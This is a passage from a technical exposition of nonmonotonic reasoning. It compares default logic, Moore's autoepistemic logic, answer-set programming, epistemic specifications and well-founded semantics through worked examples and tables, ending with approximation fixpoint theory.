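The formula (where ∧ means "and") reads, "If I believe A and do not believe that B is false, then C." Konolige (1987), in *On the Relation Between Default Theories and Autoepistemic Logic*, announced translations in both directions and a "formal equivalence" between the logics. The journal version, *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic* (Konolige 1988), explained the connection by the fact that both logics contain indexical expressions. Moore had already described K as indexical.

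The default P : Q / P shows that the equivalence fails. This self-supporting rule can conclude P only if P has already been derived, and nothing refutes its additional justification, Q. Its only extension therefore contains just the truths of logic. The translation, K P ∧ ¬K¬Q → P, lets the agent assume the prerequisite without deriving it, so it also has an expansion in which the agent believes P because it believes P. Brewka and colleagues report that the translation turns every extension into an expansion, but some expansions, like this one, come from no extension.

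In 1995 Georg Gottlob found a translation that does match extensions with Moore's expansions, but it is not modular. A modular translation handles each default separately and combines the results, so one can add a fact or a rule without retranslating the rest. Gottlob's translation of a default depends on the whole theory, and he proved that no modular translation exists. So no fixed sentence of Moore's logic can be the meaning of a single default.

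An argument worked out here, not taken from Gottlob's proof, shows the obstacle for translations that leave the facts unchanged and add no new vocabulary. With the defaults P : true / Q and Q : true / P, the only extension given the fact P contains both P and Q. The fact Q gives the same extension. Given only "P or Q", neither prerequisite can be derived, so the only extension contains just that fact and its consequences.

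Suppose a modular translation turns the two defaults into a set of sentences X. Let T be the beliefs of an ideal agent whose only beliefs about the world are P, Q and their consequences.

1. When P is the fact, T has to be an expansion. So P, X and the description of what the agent does and doesn't believe together entail Q. Therefore X and the description alone entail P → Q.
2. When Q is the fact, the same reasoning shows that X and the description entail Q → P.
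3. When the fact is "P or Q", these two conditionals yield both P and Q, and with them everything else in T. So T is an expansion here too, although Reiter's logic has no such extension.

Moore's equation closes the agent's beliefs under classical logic, where a rule for inferring Q from P becomes the conditional P → Q, which also supports reasoning by cases. In Reiter's logic, a default cannot be applied until its prerequisite has been derived.

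Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, kept Konolige's formula and attributed the mismatch to Moore's equation. They used a single operator to define a grounded kind of solution for Moore's language and an ungrounded kind for Reiter's. The same operator also yields the more cautious semantics discussed later. Konolige's translation gives an exact match when both logics use grounded solutions or both use ungrounded ones. This is consistent with Gottlob's theorem, which compares Reiter's grounded solutions with Moore's ungrounded ones. On their account, default logic is a fragment of a logic of self-knowledge whose semantics differs from the one Moore chose.

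### Theories that mention their own theorems

In their later paper, Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter had been formalizing self-knowledge from the start. Like McDermott and Doyle, he paraphrased "most birds can fly" as a rule about what the reasoner can derive. Moore did not mention Reiter when he objected to this kind of paraphrase, and his objection never became widely associated with default logic.

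Denecker and colleagues take the paraphrase literally, as a statement inside a theory about that theory's own theorems: "If this theory entails that x is a bird and does not entail that x cannot fly, then x can fly." On this reading, P is known only if it has a derivation and is unknown otherwise, so knowledge and ignorance need different treatment. In their possible-worlds test of a candidate set of worlds B, the reasoner starts with every world open and excludes a world only if some premise is false there. It counts K P as true only if P holds in all the worlds still open, but it counts ¬K P as true if P is false in some world in B. B passes if the worlds left at the end are exactly those in B.

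Under the self-supporting rule, K P → P, the candidate in which the traveller believes P fails. While worlds where P is false are still open, K P is false, so the rule holds in every world and never excludes those where P is false. Under the mutually excluding pair, the candidate in which the traveller believes P passes in one step. The traveller does not believe Q in this candidate, so ¬K Q is true from the start, and ¬K Q → P excludes every world where P is false.

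The argument is most convincing for rules without ¬K, where Reiter's logic gives exactly the set derived in stages, and less decisive once ¬K appears. Denecker and colleagues think that the well-founded semantics, which shares this treatment of K P, is a slightly more faithful account of theoremhood than Reiter's because it applies the rules directly instead of starting from a guess. They also acknowledge the difficulty with reasoning by cases, using the premise (K P ∨ ¬K P) → P, where ∨ means "or". Its condition is a tautology, so P ought to be a theorem, but the standard version of their semantics gives no extension. A more precise version does give P but is harder to compute. They know of no reasonable theory in the literature where the difference matters, apart from examples they built to show it.

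The self-knowledge reading also explains why Reiter checks justifications separately. Antoniou describes a traveller whose rules are to take a sweater if the weather may be bad and a swimsuit if it may be good. With no forecast, he packs both. His assumptions about the weather contradict each other, but "I do not derive that it will be good" and "I do not derive that it will be bad" are both true. Some later variants of default logic require all the justifications to be consistent with one another, so under them he could pack only one of the two.

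### Why it is a poor logic of "most"

Separate checks give worse results when the rules describe what is normally true. In an example by David Poole, which Antoniou discusses, a robot's arm is usable by default unless it is broken. The reasoner knows that one of the robot's two arms is broken but cannot derive which one, so both defaults apply and it concludes that both arms are usable.

Conflicts between defaults cause a similar problem. Suppose that most professors teach, that most department chairs do not, and that Jones is a professor and a department chair. Reiter's logic gives two extensions, one for each default, as it does for Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. But chairs are a special kind of professor, and Denecker and colleagues argue that a default about a narrower group should override one about a wider group. Reiter's logic gives that result only if someone writes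 the exception into the professors' rule by hand, as with the high-school dropouts.

Default logic also misses conclusions that the generalizations support. Denecker and colleagues imagine that most Swedes are blond, that most Japanese people have black hair, and that Boris is either Swedish or Japanese. We can reasonably expect Boris to be blond or black-haired. But the reasoner can derive neither "Boris is Swedish" nor "Boris is Japanese", so no default applies. We could add a combined rule with the prerequisite "Swedish or Japanese", but if we then learned that Boris has black hair, we would need yet another rule to infer that he is probably Japanese.

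Default logic does better with conventions about what is left unsaid, such as the airline clerk's. Denecker and colleagues add the example of an airport customs database that records a passenger's nationality only if it is not American. The rule "if no other nationality is derivable, the passenger is American" expresses this convention exactly.

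## Answer sets: self-knowledge as a program that can be run

The airline clerk's rule uses only a small part of default logic: plain facts, and rules that depend on what the clerk has and has not derived. Answer-set programming turns this part into a programming language. A program is a list of rules of the form

A ← B₁, …, Bₙ, not C₁, …, not Cₖ

where each letter stands for an atom, a basic sentence such as "the bridge is unsafe". The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion, and the commas mean "and". The rule lets a reasoner conclude A if it derives every B and does not derive any C. A rule without conditions is a fact.

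Programmers used "not" long before anyone agreed on its meaning. In 1975 the developers of Prolog added a version that treats a failed search for P as showing that P is false. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, point out that this was unsound by the standards of the time, because logicians understood a program as a set of conditionals between positive statements, and no negative statement follows from those. The conclusions were often sensible anyway, but under the rule P ← P, a search for P leads back to itself and never ends. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, add that once conditions may contain "not", the usual methods for deriving negative conclusions refer to themselves and can become paradoxical.

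In *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987), Gelfond proposed reading "not C" as "I do not believe C", or ¬K C in Moore's logic. In some programs, the rules fall into layers, so that "not" applies only to atoms that lower layers have settled. Gelfond proved that the translation of such a program has exactly one expansion, which gives the same answers as the accepted account of these programs. The self-defeating rule and the mutually excluding pair don't fit into layers, but a test that Gelfond and Lifschitz published in 1988 covers them too.

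### The Gelfond-Lifschitz test

The test takes a program and a candidate set of atoms, S.

1. Guess S.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition not C with C in S.
3. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. They are true, because their atoms are not in S.
4. Start from the facts and apply the remaining rules until they yield nothing new.
5. Compare the result with S. If the two are equal, S is an answer set.

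The program left after step 3, called the reduct, contains no "not", so conclusions can safely be derived in stages. As in Reiter's logic, the guess settles only the negative conditions. The table shows the test applied to the three test rules.

| Program | Guess | Reduct | Derived from the reduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ← P | nothing | P ← P | nothing (agrees) |
| | P | P ← P | nothing |
| P ← not P | nothing | P | P |
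| | P | empty | nothing |
| Q ← not P and P ← not Q | nothing | Q and P | P, Q |
| | P | P | P (agrees) |
| | Q | Q | Q (agrees) |
| | P, Q | empty | nothing |

Reiter's extensions gave the same results, and this holds in general. If we turn each rule into a default with the Bs as its prerequisite, ¬C₁ to ¬Cₖ as its justifications and A as its conclusion, the answer sets are exactly the sets of atoms in the extensions. According to Denecker and colleagues, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux independently used default logic to interpret programs, and their semantics coincides with this one.

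The answer sets also match Moore's expansions if we use Gelfond's translation, which puts K only where the program has "not". The rule P ← P then becomes P → P, which is logically true and gives no reason to believe P. If we also put K in front of positive conditions, the rule becomes K P → P, and the self-supported expansion returns. Reasoning by cases ruled out a simple translation of defaults in general, but it is not a problem here. Once the guess has settled the ¬K conditions, only facts and conditionals between atoms remain, and any atom that follows from these by cases can also be derived step by step.

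In 1994 François Fages described answer sets in a way that makes their groundedness explicit. *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle* (Shen and Eiter, 2025) explains that he called a set of atoms well-supported if its atoms can be ordered so that each has a rule to back it. The rule's conditions must hold in the set, and its positive conditions must all come earlier in the order. An answer set is a well-supported set that also satisfies every rule of the program.

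An atom's absence from an answer set means that the agent does not believe it, which is weaker than believing it false. Denecker and colleagues illustrate this with the one-rule program P ← not Q, where P means that a man separated from his family by an earthquake is unhappy, and Q means that his family is safe. The only answer set is {P}. If the program lists what the man knows, he is unhappy because he does not know that his family is safe. Other researchers read programs as definitions, with "not" as ordinary negation. No rule makes Q true, so on that reading the family is not safe. Both readings use the same formal test, so two programmers can run the same program and disagree about what its output means.

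Gelfond and Lifschitz later allowed ordinary negation, ¬, alongside "not", so that programs could express both "believed false" and "not believed". An agent with the rule Cross ← not Unsafe crosses if it has no evidence of danger. With the rule Cross ← ¬Unsafe, it crosses only if it can derive that the bridge is not unsafe.

### Generating options and discarding them

The mutually excluding rules Bridge ← not Ferry and Ferry ← not Bridge produce two answer sets, one for each way of crossing the river. Having two solutions is awkward when a program describes the world but useful when it lists options. Programmers call such rules choice rules. A program with n independent pairs has 2ⁿ candidate plans.

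A constraint removes the candidates that the programmer does not want. One writes it as a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow, so "← not Across" discards every candidate that lacks Across. This is shorthand for a self-defeating rule. Let F be an atom that appears nowhere else, and add

F ← not Across, not F.

If a candidate contains Across, the test deletes this rule. If a candidate lacks Across, the rule works like F ← not F, so the candidate fails the test whether or not it contains F.

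A new example combines these parts. The driver of a heavy truck has to reach the far bank.

1. Bridge ← not Ferry
2. Ferry ← not Bridge
3. Truck
4. Unsafe ← Bridge, Truck
5. Across ← Bridge, not Unsafe
6. Across ← Ferry, not Cancelled
7. ← not Across

Rules 1 and 2 allow exactly one way of crossing, so there are two cases.

- Suppose that the driver takes the bridge. Rules 3 and 4 give Truck and Unsafe, so the candidate is {Bridge, Truck, Unsafe}. The test deletes rule 2 because Bridge is in the candidate, and rule 5 because Unsafe is. The reduct yields the same three atoms, so the candidate would be an answer set of rules 1 to 6. It lacks Across, so rule 7 discards it.
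- Suppose that the driver takes the ferry. The candidate is {Ferry, Truck, Across}. The test deletes rule 1, and rule 2 becomes the fact Ferry. Rule 6 becomes Across ← Ferry, which yields Across. The result agrees with the candidate and satisfies rule 7.

In the only answer set, the driver takes the ferry. If we add the fact Cancelled, rule 6 no longer applies and the program has no answer set. This is the correct result, because neither option gets the truck across.

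The truck driver's original rules, Cross ← not Unsafe and Unsafe ← Cross, had no answer set, because deriving Cross made Unsafe true, which blocked the only rule for deriving Cross. In the new program, the choice rules generate the option of crossing the bridge whether or not it is safe, the other rules derive its consequences, and the constraint then eliminates it. The driver can therefore describe the dangerous option consistently before ruling it out.

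Testing one guess is quick, but each extra atom doubles the number of possible guesses. Solvers such as clingo search through them, and programmers use these solvers for planning, diagnosis and other combinatorial problems.

### Asking about every answer set

The condition "not C" concerns the answer set under construction and no other. This is too narrow if a program has several answer sets because the agent lacks information. Gelfond and Lifschitz's standard example is a college that awards scholarships:

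- Eligible ← High
- Eligible ← Minority, Fair
- ¬Eligible ← ¬Fair, ¬High
- Interview ← not Eligible, not ¬Eligible

High grades make a student eligible, and so do fair grades if the student belongs to a minority. A student whose grades are neither fair nor high is ineligible. The college interviews anyone whose eligibility it cannot determine. In Denecker and colleagues' version, it interviews Brit because it knows she belongs to a minority but has no record of her grades. It also interviews David, who has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, because the policy does not cover his case. This program has one answer set, so plain "not" is enough to express the interview rule.

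Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, describe a student, Mike, for whom it fails. The college knows only "Fair or High" about him. A program can state such a fact if we redefine an answer set as a minimal set of atoms that satisfies the reduct. Mike then has two answer sets, {High, Eligible} and {Fair, Interview}. The college interviews him only in the second, although it does not know whether he is eligible.

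A programmer can find out from outside whether Eligible is in every answer set by adding a constraint that discards the answer sets with Eligible and checking whether any remain. But no rule of the program can use the result. In 1991 Gelfond therefore proposed epistemic specifications, programs in which K P means that P is in every answer set and M P means that it is in at least one. The college's last rule becomes

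Interview ← not K Eligible, not K ¬Eligible.

The rule's condition now depends on all the answer sets, which the rule itself helps determine. Gelfond handled this circularity as before, except that the guess is now a nonempty collection of sets, W. He replaced K P with "true" if every set in W contains P, and M P with "true" if at least one does. Each becomes "false" otherwise. W is a world view if the answer sets of the resulting ordinary program are exactly the sets in W. *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain* (2025) still starts from this definition.

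For Mike, we can guess the collection {Fair, Interview} and {High, Eligible, Interview}. Eligible is missing from the first set and ¬Eligible from both, so K Eligible and K ¬Eligible are false. The last rule then becomes the fact Interview, and the resulting program has exactly these two answer sets, so the guess is a world view. The college interviews Mike in both sets. No other guess works. If a guess made K Eligible true, the interview rule would drop out, leaving {High, Eligible} and {Fair}, and Eligible is not in both. A guess that made K ¬Eligible true would also fail, since nothing in the program establishes that his grades are neither fair nor high. If we add the rule Appointment ← K Interview, Mike also gets an appointment in both sets.

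M helps when the airline clerk knows only that a flight leaves in the morning or in the afternoon. With plain "not", he still denies one of the two in each answer set. With the rule ¬Flight ← not M Flight, he denies only flights that appear in no answer set, so he can deny an evening flight and remain undecided about the other two.

An agent that has to choose a plan without full information needs K for another reason. In an example from Fandinno and colleagues, an attacker may be able to take over a machine through either of two network services, depending on conditions that the defender does not know. The defender can close each service. If she uses ordinary choice rules and discards the answer sets in which the attack succeeds, she will find some in which she closes nothing and the attacker merely lacks an account. To find a defence that works in every case, she writes the mutually excluding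 pair with K for each service:

- Close ← not K Open
- Open ← not K Close

In each world view, she now makes the same decision in every answer set. The constraint "← M Takeover" discards a world view if the attack succeeds in any of its answer sets. Of the four combinations, only closing both services satisfies this constraint.

### Self-support returns

The program P ← K P has two world views. If we guess the collection that contains only the empty set, K P is false, the rule is removed, and the empty set is the only answer set. If we guess the collection that contains only {P}, K P is true, the rule becomes the fact P, and {P} is the only answer set. The second world view again permits the self-supported belief in P.

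Answer sets had excluded such beliefs, because positive conditions need a derivation. But Gelfond's test replaces K P with "true" whenever K P holds in the guessed world view, as in Moore's logic. *Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas, 2019) shows that if we add "P or not P" for every atom P, which lets each atom be true or false without a reason, the world views are exactly the possible-world versions of Moore's expansions. If we don't add these rules, the agent needs a reason for each atom inside an answer set, but it can still believe atoms without a reason through K.

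Teodor Przymusinski noticed the problem, which surprised Gelfond and his collaborators. Gelfond tried for some years to repair the definition, gave up, and returned to it in 2011. Fandinno and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to write P ← K P, but reasonable rules can have the same effect. Under one such rule, a place is reachable if the agent knows that a place with a road to it is reachable. If c and d have roads only to each other, a world view can include both as reachable, with each justified only by the other.

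### Competing repairs

Gelfond's 2011 version changes what replaces K P. If the guess makes K P true and the condition is not under a "not", the test replaces it by P instead of by "true". The program P ← K P becomes P ← P, which derives nothing, so the self-supported world view disappears. But this repair fails for the program

- P or Q
- P ← K Q
- Q ← K P.

The collection of {P} and {Q} is a reasonable world view. It makes K P and K Q false, leaving only "P or Q". But the collection that contains only {P, Q} is also a world view. The last two rules become P ← Q and Q ← P, and together with "P or Q" they have {P, Q} as their only answer set. The agent then believes both atoms, although the program justifies believing only that at least one is true.

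In 2016 Shen and Eiter added a comparison between world views. They kept only those that make as many statements of the form "not K P" true as possible, so that the agent claims no more knowledge than it must. The collection of {P} and {Q} makes both "not K P" and "not K Q" true, so it is preferred to the collection with {P, Q}. But the comparison rules out the self-supported collection, the one with {P, Q}, only if there is a better candidate. Cabalar and colleagues add the constraint "← not K P", which removes the better candidate, so the self-supported one is kept.

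Cabalar and colleagues concluded that researchers had been repairing individual examples without defining the fault. They call a world view unfounded if it contains atoms that no rule justifies independently. A rule cannot justify an atom by using K about another atom whose own support is in question. In the world view with {P, Q}, the rule "P or Q" justifies neither atom, since the other already makes the rule true. The rule P ← K Q cannot justify P because Q is also in question, and Q ← K P cannot justify Q for the same reason. The world view is therefore unfounded. Cabalar and colleagues combine Moore's logic with a logic for answer sets and prove that the resulting world views are exactly Gelfond's original ones minus the unfounded ones. Under the combined logic, the program has no world view once the constraint "← not K P" is added.

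Foundedness is one of three conditions researchers used to compare these definitions. The second, subjective constraint monotonicity, requires that adding a constraint on what the agent knows may remove world views but never create them. The network defender relies on this when she discards unsafe plans. The third, epistemic splitting, applies to programs whose upper layer refers to the lower layer only through K or M. It requires that one can solve the lower layer first, then treat the upper layer's conditions as questions about the result.

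Fandinno and colleagues use this program to test splitting:

- P or Q
- S ← K P
- ← not S

Solving the lower layer, "P or Q", gives {P} and {Q}, so K P is false. Nothing then derives S, which the constraint requires, so there is no world view. Gelfond's 2011 version nevertheless has a world view whose only answer set is {P, S}. Guessing that K P is true turns the second rule into S ← P. The constraint then discards the answer set {Q} because it lacks S, leaving only {P, S}. The agent knows P because the program requires S, which is a form of wishful thinking. The 2016 version gives the same result.

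The table lists the results that Fandinno and colleagues collect. *Founded (Auto)Epistemic Equilibrium Logic Satisfies Epistemic Splitting* (2019) contains the proof that Gelfond's 2011 version satisfies constraint monotonicity.

| Definition | Constraints only remove world views | Layers can come in turn | No unfounded world views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelfond's original | yes | yes | no |
| Gelfond, 2011 | yes | no | no |
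| Shen and Eiter, 2016 | no | no | no |
| Cabalar and colleagues, 2019 | yes | yes | yes |

The founded definition meets all three conditions but does not remove every doubtful belief. If we add P ← K P to the program that tests splitting, every definition in the table gives the program a single world view, which contains only {P, S}. "P or Q" gives the agent a reason to have P in some answer sets, which is enough to make the world view founded. But only P ← K P explains why P is in all of them. Fandinno and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid such cases.

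Shen and Eiter argue that a good definition need not satisfy constraint monotonicity or foundedness, a position that *Constraint Monotonicity, Epistemic Splitting and Foundedness Can in General Be Too Strong* (2020) had already defended. One of their counterexamples, which does not use K, is a program with the rules "A or B" and "A or C" and constraints that require both A and C. Shen and Eiter treat each "or" as a separate choice. One can choose A from the first rule and C from the second, so they expect the answer set {A, C}. The Gelfond-Lifschitz test rejects it because the smaller set {A} already satisfies both rules. Without the constraint that requires C, {A} is the only answer set they expect, so for them adding a constraint can create an answer set.

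This disagreement is about the meaning of "or". If "A or C" is an instruction to pick one, the reasoner needs no further reason to pick C. If it means only that at least one of them is true, A already makes it true and nothing supports C. The second reading fits better with the principle Gelfond gave for answer sets, that a rational agent believes only what it must.

Shen and Eiter replace the disputed conditions with three others. Every answer set must be well-supported, in a sense that extends Fages's definition to more complex programs. An atom must be false in an answer set unless assuming it is false leads to inconsistency. The agent must not know a statement unless assuming that the agent doesn't know it leads to inconsistency. They define world views that meet exactly these conditions, and show that the resulting semantics satisfies neither constraint monotonicity nor foundedness.

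The founded definition, in turn, violates their condition on ignorance. If M P means "I do not know that P is false", the program P ← M P has two founded world views, one with only the empty set and one with only {P}, the same as under Gelfond's original definition. Shen and Eiter reject the first because in it the agent claims to know that P is false when it could consistently have left the matter open. Others have argued for the opposite choice because "P is possible" should, in their view, need support just as "P is known" does. There is no agreed definition of a world view, and *XLOG* (2026), a logic engine that runs on graphics processors, lets its users choose between two.

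## The cautious view: one solution that may leave questions open

To find a Moore expansion, a Reiter extension or an answer set, one guesses the whole set of conclusions and then checks the guess. Several guesses may pass, or none. In the well-founded approach, the reasoner instead assumes nothing that it might later have to withdraw, draws every conclusion it safely can, and leaves the remaining questions undecided. Every theory then has exactly one solution, although the solution may be incomplete.

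K Unsafe is undecided if the theory does not settle whether the agent derives that a bridge is unsafe. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (1998), in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, call this condition meta-ignorance. It differs from ordinary ignorance, in which an agent with no information about the bridge does not derive that it is unsafe, so K Unsafe is false and the agent can act on that. Moore's ideal agent is never meta-ignorant, because it believes either K φ or ¬K φ for every φ.

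### Starting from no assumptions

The premises P, ¬K P → Q and K Q → Q, on which the staged computation at the start went wrong, show why caution is needed. A traveller has settled on the left road (P). He will take the right road (Q) if he does not derive that he takes the left, and also if he derives that he takes the right.

If we start from total ignorance, with all four worlds possible, and apply Moore's operator repeatedly, only the world where P and Q are both true remains. The traveller still believes Q because of K Q → Q, even though his original reason for it disappeared when he derived P.

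Denecker and colleagues trace the error to the starting point. Total ignorance assumes that every world is possible, including worlds where P is false, even though it looks like an absence of assumptions. This is harmless if no rule has ¬K in its condition, because if K P holds when too many worlds are considered possible, it still holds after some of them are ruled out. But ¬K P may hold only because of a world that is later ruled out.

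They therefore sort worlds into three groups: possible, impossible and unsettled. For a sentence φ without K,

- K φ is true if φ is true in every world that is possible or unsettled;
- K φ is false if φ is false in at least one possible world;
- otherwise K φ is undecided.

A conditional is true if its condition is false or its conclusion is true, false if its condition is true and its conclusion is false, and undecided otherwise. An unsettled world becomes possible once every premise is true in it, and impossible once some premise is false in it.

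At the start, every world is unsettled. The two worlds without P violate the first premise, so they become impossible. The world with both P and Q satisfies all three premises whatever the truth values of K P and K Q, so it becomes possible. P is true in every remaining world, so K P is true. The rule ¬K P → Q therefore holds in the last unsettled world, where P is true and Q is false.

Without the third premise, that world would now become possible and the traveller would be finished. The premise leaves him stuck, because K Q → Q holds in that world only if K Q is false, and K Q is false only if that world is possible.

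This procedure is the Kripke-Kleene construction. Melvin Fitting introduced the name for logic programs in 1985, after Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic and Saul Kripke's theory of truth. One can settle the worlds in any order and get the same result. Denecker and colleagues prove that if the construction makes K φ true, then φ belongs to all of Moore's expansions, and if it makes K φ false, then φ belongs to none. If it settles every world, there is exactly one expansion. This also explains why the traveller gets stuck. His premises have two expansions, one with Q and one without, and a result that has to fit both leaves open whether he derives Q.

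### Ignorance as the default

The Kripke-Kleene construction requires a reason to call a world possible, just as it requires a reason to call it impossible. But excluding a world adds to what the agent knows, while admitting one only adds to its ignorance. If K P means "I derive P", then only knowledge needs a derivation. The well-founded construction therefore adds one more kind of step:

We choose a set of unsettled worlds and suppose that all of them are possible. If every premise is then true in each of them, we mark them as possible.

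The traveller supposes that the world where P is true and Q is false is possible. K Q is then false, so K Q → Q holds in that world and the supposition passes the check. He ends up believing P, with no opinion about Q.

| World | Moore's operator, from total ignorance | Kripke-Kleene | Well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | possible | possible | possible |
| P without Q | impossible | unsettled | possible |
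| Q without P | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| neither | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The new step is a supposition, but the agent never has to take it back. The check counts a premise as true only if it stays true however the remaining unsettled worlds turn out. Denecker and colleagues show that all sequences of such steps lead to the same final result.

They also give an example in which the Kripke-Kleene construction cannot begin, K P ↔ Q, where ↔ means "if and only if". It can be read as "My alarm sounds if and only if I derive that the bridge is unsafe." No world satisfies or violates this premise until K Unsafe has a value, so every world stays unsettled. In the well-founded construction, the agent supposes that the two worlds with a silent alarm are possible. The bridge is safe in one of them, so K Unsafe is false, and both worlds satisfy the premise. The worlds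 in which the alarm sounds now violate it, so the agent rules them out. It concludes that its alarm is silent, as one would expect of an agent that knows nothing about the bridge.

### The test rules

The entries for the self-defeating rule are new calculations; the others follow Denecker and colleagues.

| Premises | Kripke-Kleene | Well-founded |
|---|---|---|
| K P → P | K P undecided | K P false |
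| ¬K P → P | K P undecided | K P undecided |
| ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P | both undecided | both undecided |

Under the self-supporting rule, K P → P, the world with P is possible whether or not K P is true. The agent then supposes that the world without P is also possible. This makes K P false, so the rule holds there too. The agent therefore does not derive P, which is a complete answer and agrees with Reiter's.

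Under the self-defeating rule, ¬K P → P, the same supposition fails. If the world without P is possible, K P is false, and the rule then requires P. But the agent cannot exclude this world either, because it would first have to know that K P is false. That requires a possible world without P, and the only candidate is the world it is trying to exclude. So K P remains undecided. The truck driver at the bridge is in the same position about both "cross" and "unsafe".

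Under the mutually excluding pair, only the world with both P and Q becomes possible. To admit the world with P alone, the agent would first have to make K P true by excluding every world without P. That requires K Q to be false, which in turn requires a possible world without Q. The same holds for the world with Q alone, with the letters exchanged. Moore and Reiter let the agent choose between the two by guessing, but a cautious agent has no reason to favour either.

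Theories of truth differ in the same way. Kripke's theory leaves both "This sentence is false" (the liar sentence) and "This sentence is true" without a truth value. Fitting refined it in 1997 with the well-founded construction, which makes "This sentence is true" false but still gives the liar sentence no value.

### Four kinds of fixed point

The general theory behind these constructions is approximation fixpoint theory, which Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński introduced in 2000. It starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem about monotone operators. An operator O is monotone if enlarging the input either enlarges the output or leaves it unchanged. If the possible inputs form a complete lattice, an ordering in which every collection has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, a monotone O has a least fixed point. Applying O repeatedly, starting from the bottom of the lattice, reaches that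 point. Rules with ¬K make the operator nonmonotone, so the theorem no longer applies.

The remedy is to apply the theorem to pairs of bounds. Here x ≤ y means that state y contains at least as much knowledge as state x. A pair (x, y) with x ≤ y stands for all the states between x and y, and it becomes more precise as its bounds move closer together. In the possible-worlds constructions, the lower bound on knowledge leaves open every world not yet marked impossible, and the upper bound leaves open only the worlds already marked possible.

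An approximating operator A maps pairs to pairs and meets two conditions:

1. A more precise input never gives a less precise output.
2. If the bounds are equal, A does what O does: A(x, x) = (O(x), O(x)).

The first condition makes A monotone in precision, so A has a least precise fixed point even if O has none.

We need one more operator, S. Let A₁(x, y) be the lower bound that A returns. To compute S(y), we hold y fixed and apply A₁ repeatedly, starting from the state with the least knowledge and using each result as the next x. The limit is S(y). This is Reiter's method, with y as the guess against which he checks justifications. For logic programs, S(y) is the set of atoms that the Gelfond-Lifschitz test derives from the reduct when y is the guess.

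Denecker and colleagues obtain the main accounts of all three formalisms from A:

| Kind of solution | Condition | Default logic | Moore's language | Logic programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke-Kleene | least precise (x, y) with A(x, y) = (x, y) | Kripke-Kleene extension | Kripke-Kleene extension | Kripke-Kleene semantics |
| Supported | O(x) = x | weak extensions | Moore's expansions | supported models |
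| Stable | S(x) = x | Reiter's extensions | stable extensions | answer sets |
| Well-founded | least precise (x, y) with x = S(y) and y = S(x) | well-founded extension | well-founded extension | well-founded semantics |

Weak extensions and supported models let a conclusion support itself, as Moore's expansions do. Konolige's translation turns each kind of default logic solution into the one beside it in its row.

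Anyone who finds a suitable A for a new formalism gets all four accounts at once. *A Category-Theoretic Perspective on Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2025) lists applications from database theory to argumentation. *Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2026) extends the method to programs whose sentences can be true to a degree.

### When the answer is complete

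If the well-founded solution leaves nothing undecided, it is the only stable solution. Any stable solution x satisfies x = S(x), so the pair (x, x) meets the condition in the last row of the table. The well-founded pair is the least precise pair that meets this condition, so x lies between the bounds of the well-founded pair. When nothing is undecided, those bounds are equal, and x must equal both. In default logic, a complete well-founded solution is therefore the theory's only extension.

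The converse fails, because a program can have exactly one answer set while its well-founded solution leaves questions open. In the program where the truck driver must reach the far bank and chooses between the bridge and the ferry, the only answer set has him take the ferry. A new calculation shows that the well-founded solution settles only that he has a truck and that the ferry is not cancelled. The choice is a pair of rules that exclude each other, and the constraint that eliminates the bridge is shorthand for a self-defeating rule. The cautious reasoner leaves both undecided, so it does not find the only plan that works.

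A theory's structure can guarantee a complete answer. In *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, Apt, Blair and Walker call a program stratified if its rules fall into layers of the kind Gelfond used, with "not" applied only to atoms from lower layers. This can be tested by drawing an arrow from each rule's conclusion to every atom in its conditions, and marking the arrow if the atom stands under "not". The program is stratified if no loop of arrows contains a marked one. The truck driver's original rules, Cross ← not Unsafe and Unsafe ← Cross, fail the test because a marked arrow leads from Cross to Unsafe and an unmarked one leads back. The rule P ← P passes because its loop contains no marked arrow.

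Stratified programs always have a complete well-founded solution. For Moore's language, Gelfond used a stricter condition, under which a rule may apply K only to sentences already settled in lower layers. This also excludes K P → P, and even the Kripke-Kleene construction gives a complete answer for every consistent theory that meets the condition. He advised designers of knowledge systems to keep to such theories, as programmers do with standard data structures. Denecker and colleagues expect experts to do this without being told, because people who write rules of inference normally intend them to determine what follows.

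The cautious solution is also cheaper to compute. For a program without variables, begin with no atoms as the lower bound and all atoms as the upper bound. In each round, replace the pair (x, y) with (S(y), S(x)). The traveller's premises become the program P, Q ← not P, Q ← Q, and the bounds change as follows:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | P, Q |
| 1 | P | P, Q |
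| 2 | P | P |

Every round settles at least one more atom until the bounds stop changing, so n atoms need at most n rounds, plus one to confirm the result. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the program. By contrast, deciding whether an atom belongs to every answer set is co-NP-complete, which probably rules out any polynomial-time method. Denecker and colleagues report that some solvers therefore compute the well-founded solution first and search for answer sets only among the atoms it leaves undecided.

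Default theories and theories in Moore's language require more computation, because each step has to test which sentences follow from others. Computing the well-founded solution takes polynomially many such tests. Deciding whether an expansion or extension exists belongs to a still harder class of problems, under standard assumptions, because one has to search through guesses as well as test them.

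### Reasoning by cases

The cautious view is weakest where a conclusion follows whichever way an undecided question turns out. This is why the standard version fails to derive P from (K P ∨ ¬K P) → P, although the condition is a tautology. In Kleene's logic the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, so while K P is undecided, ¬K P and K P ∨ ¬K P are undecided too. The world without P stays unsettled, and supposing it possible fails because the premise is then false there.

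Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Ultimate approximations in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems*, repair this by choosing the most precise A that an operator O allows. Given the bounds x and y, one applies O to every state z between them and takes the tightest bounds on the results:

U(x, y) = (greatest lower bound of all O(z), least upper bound of all O(z)).

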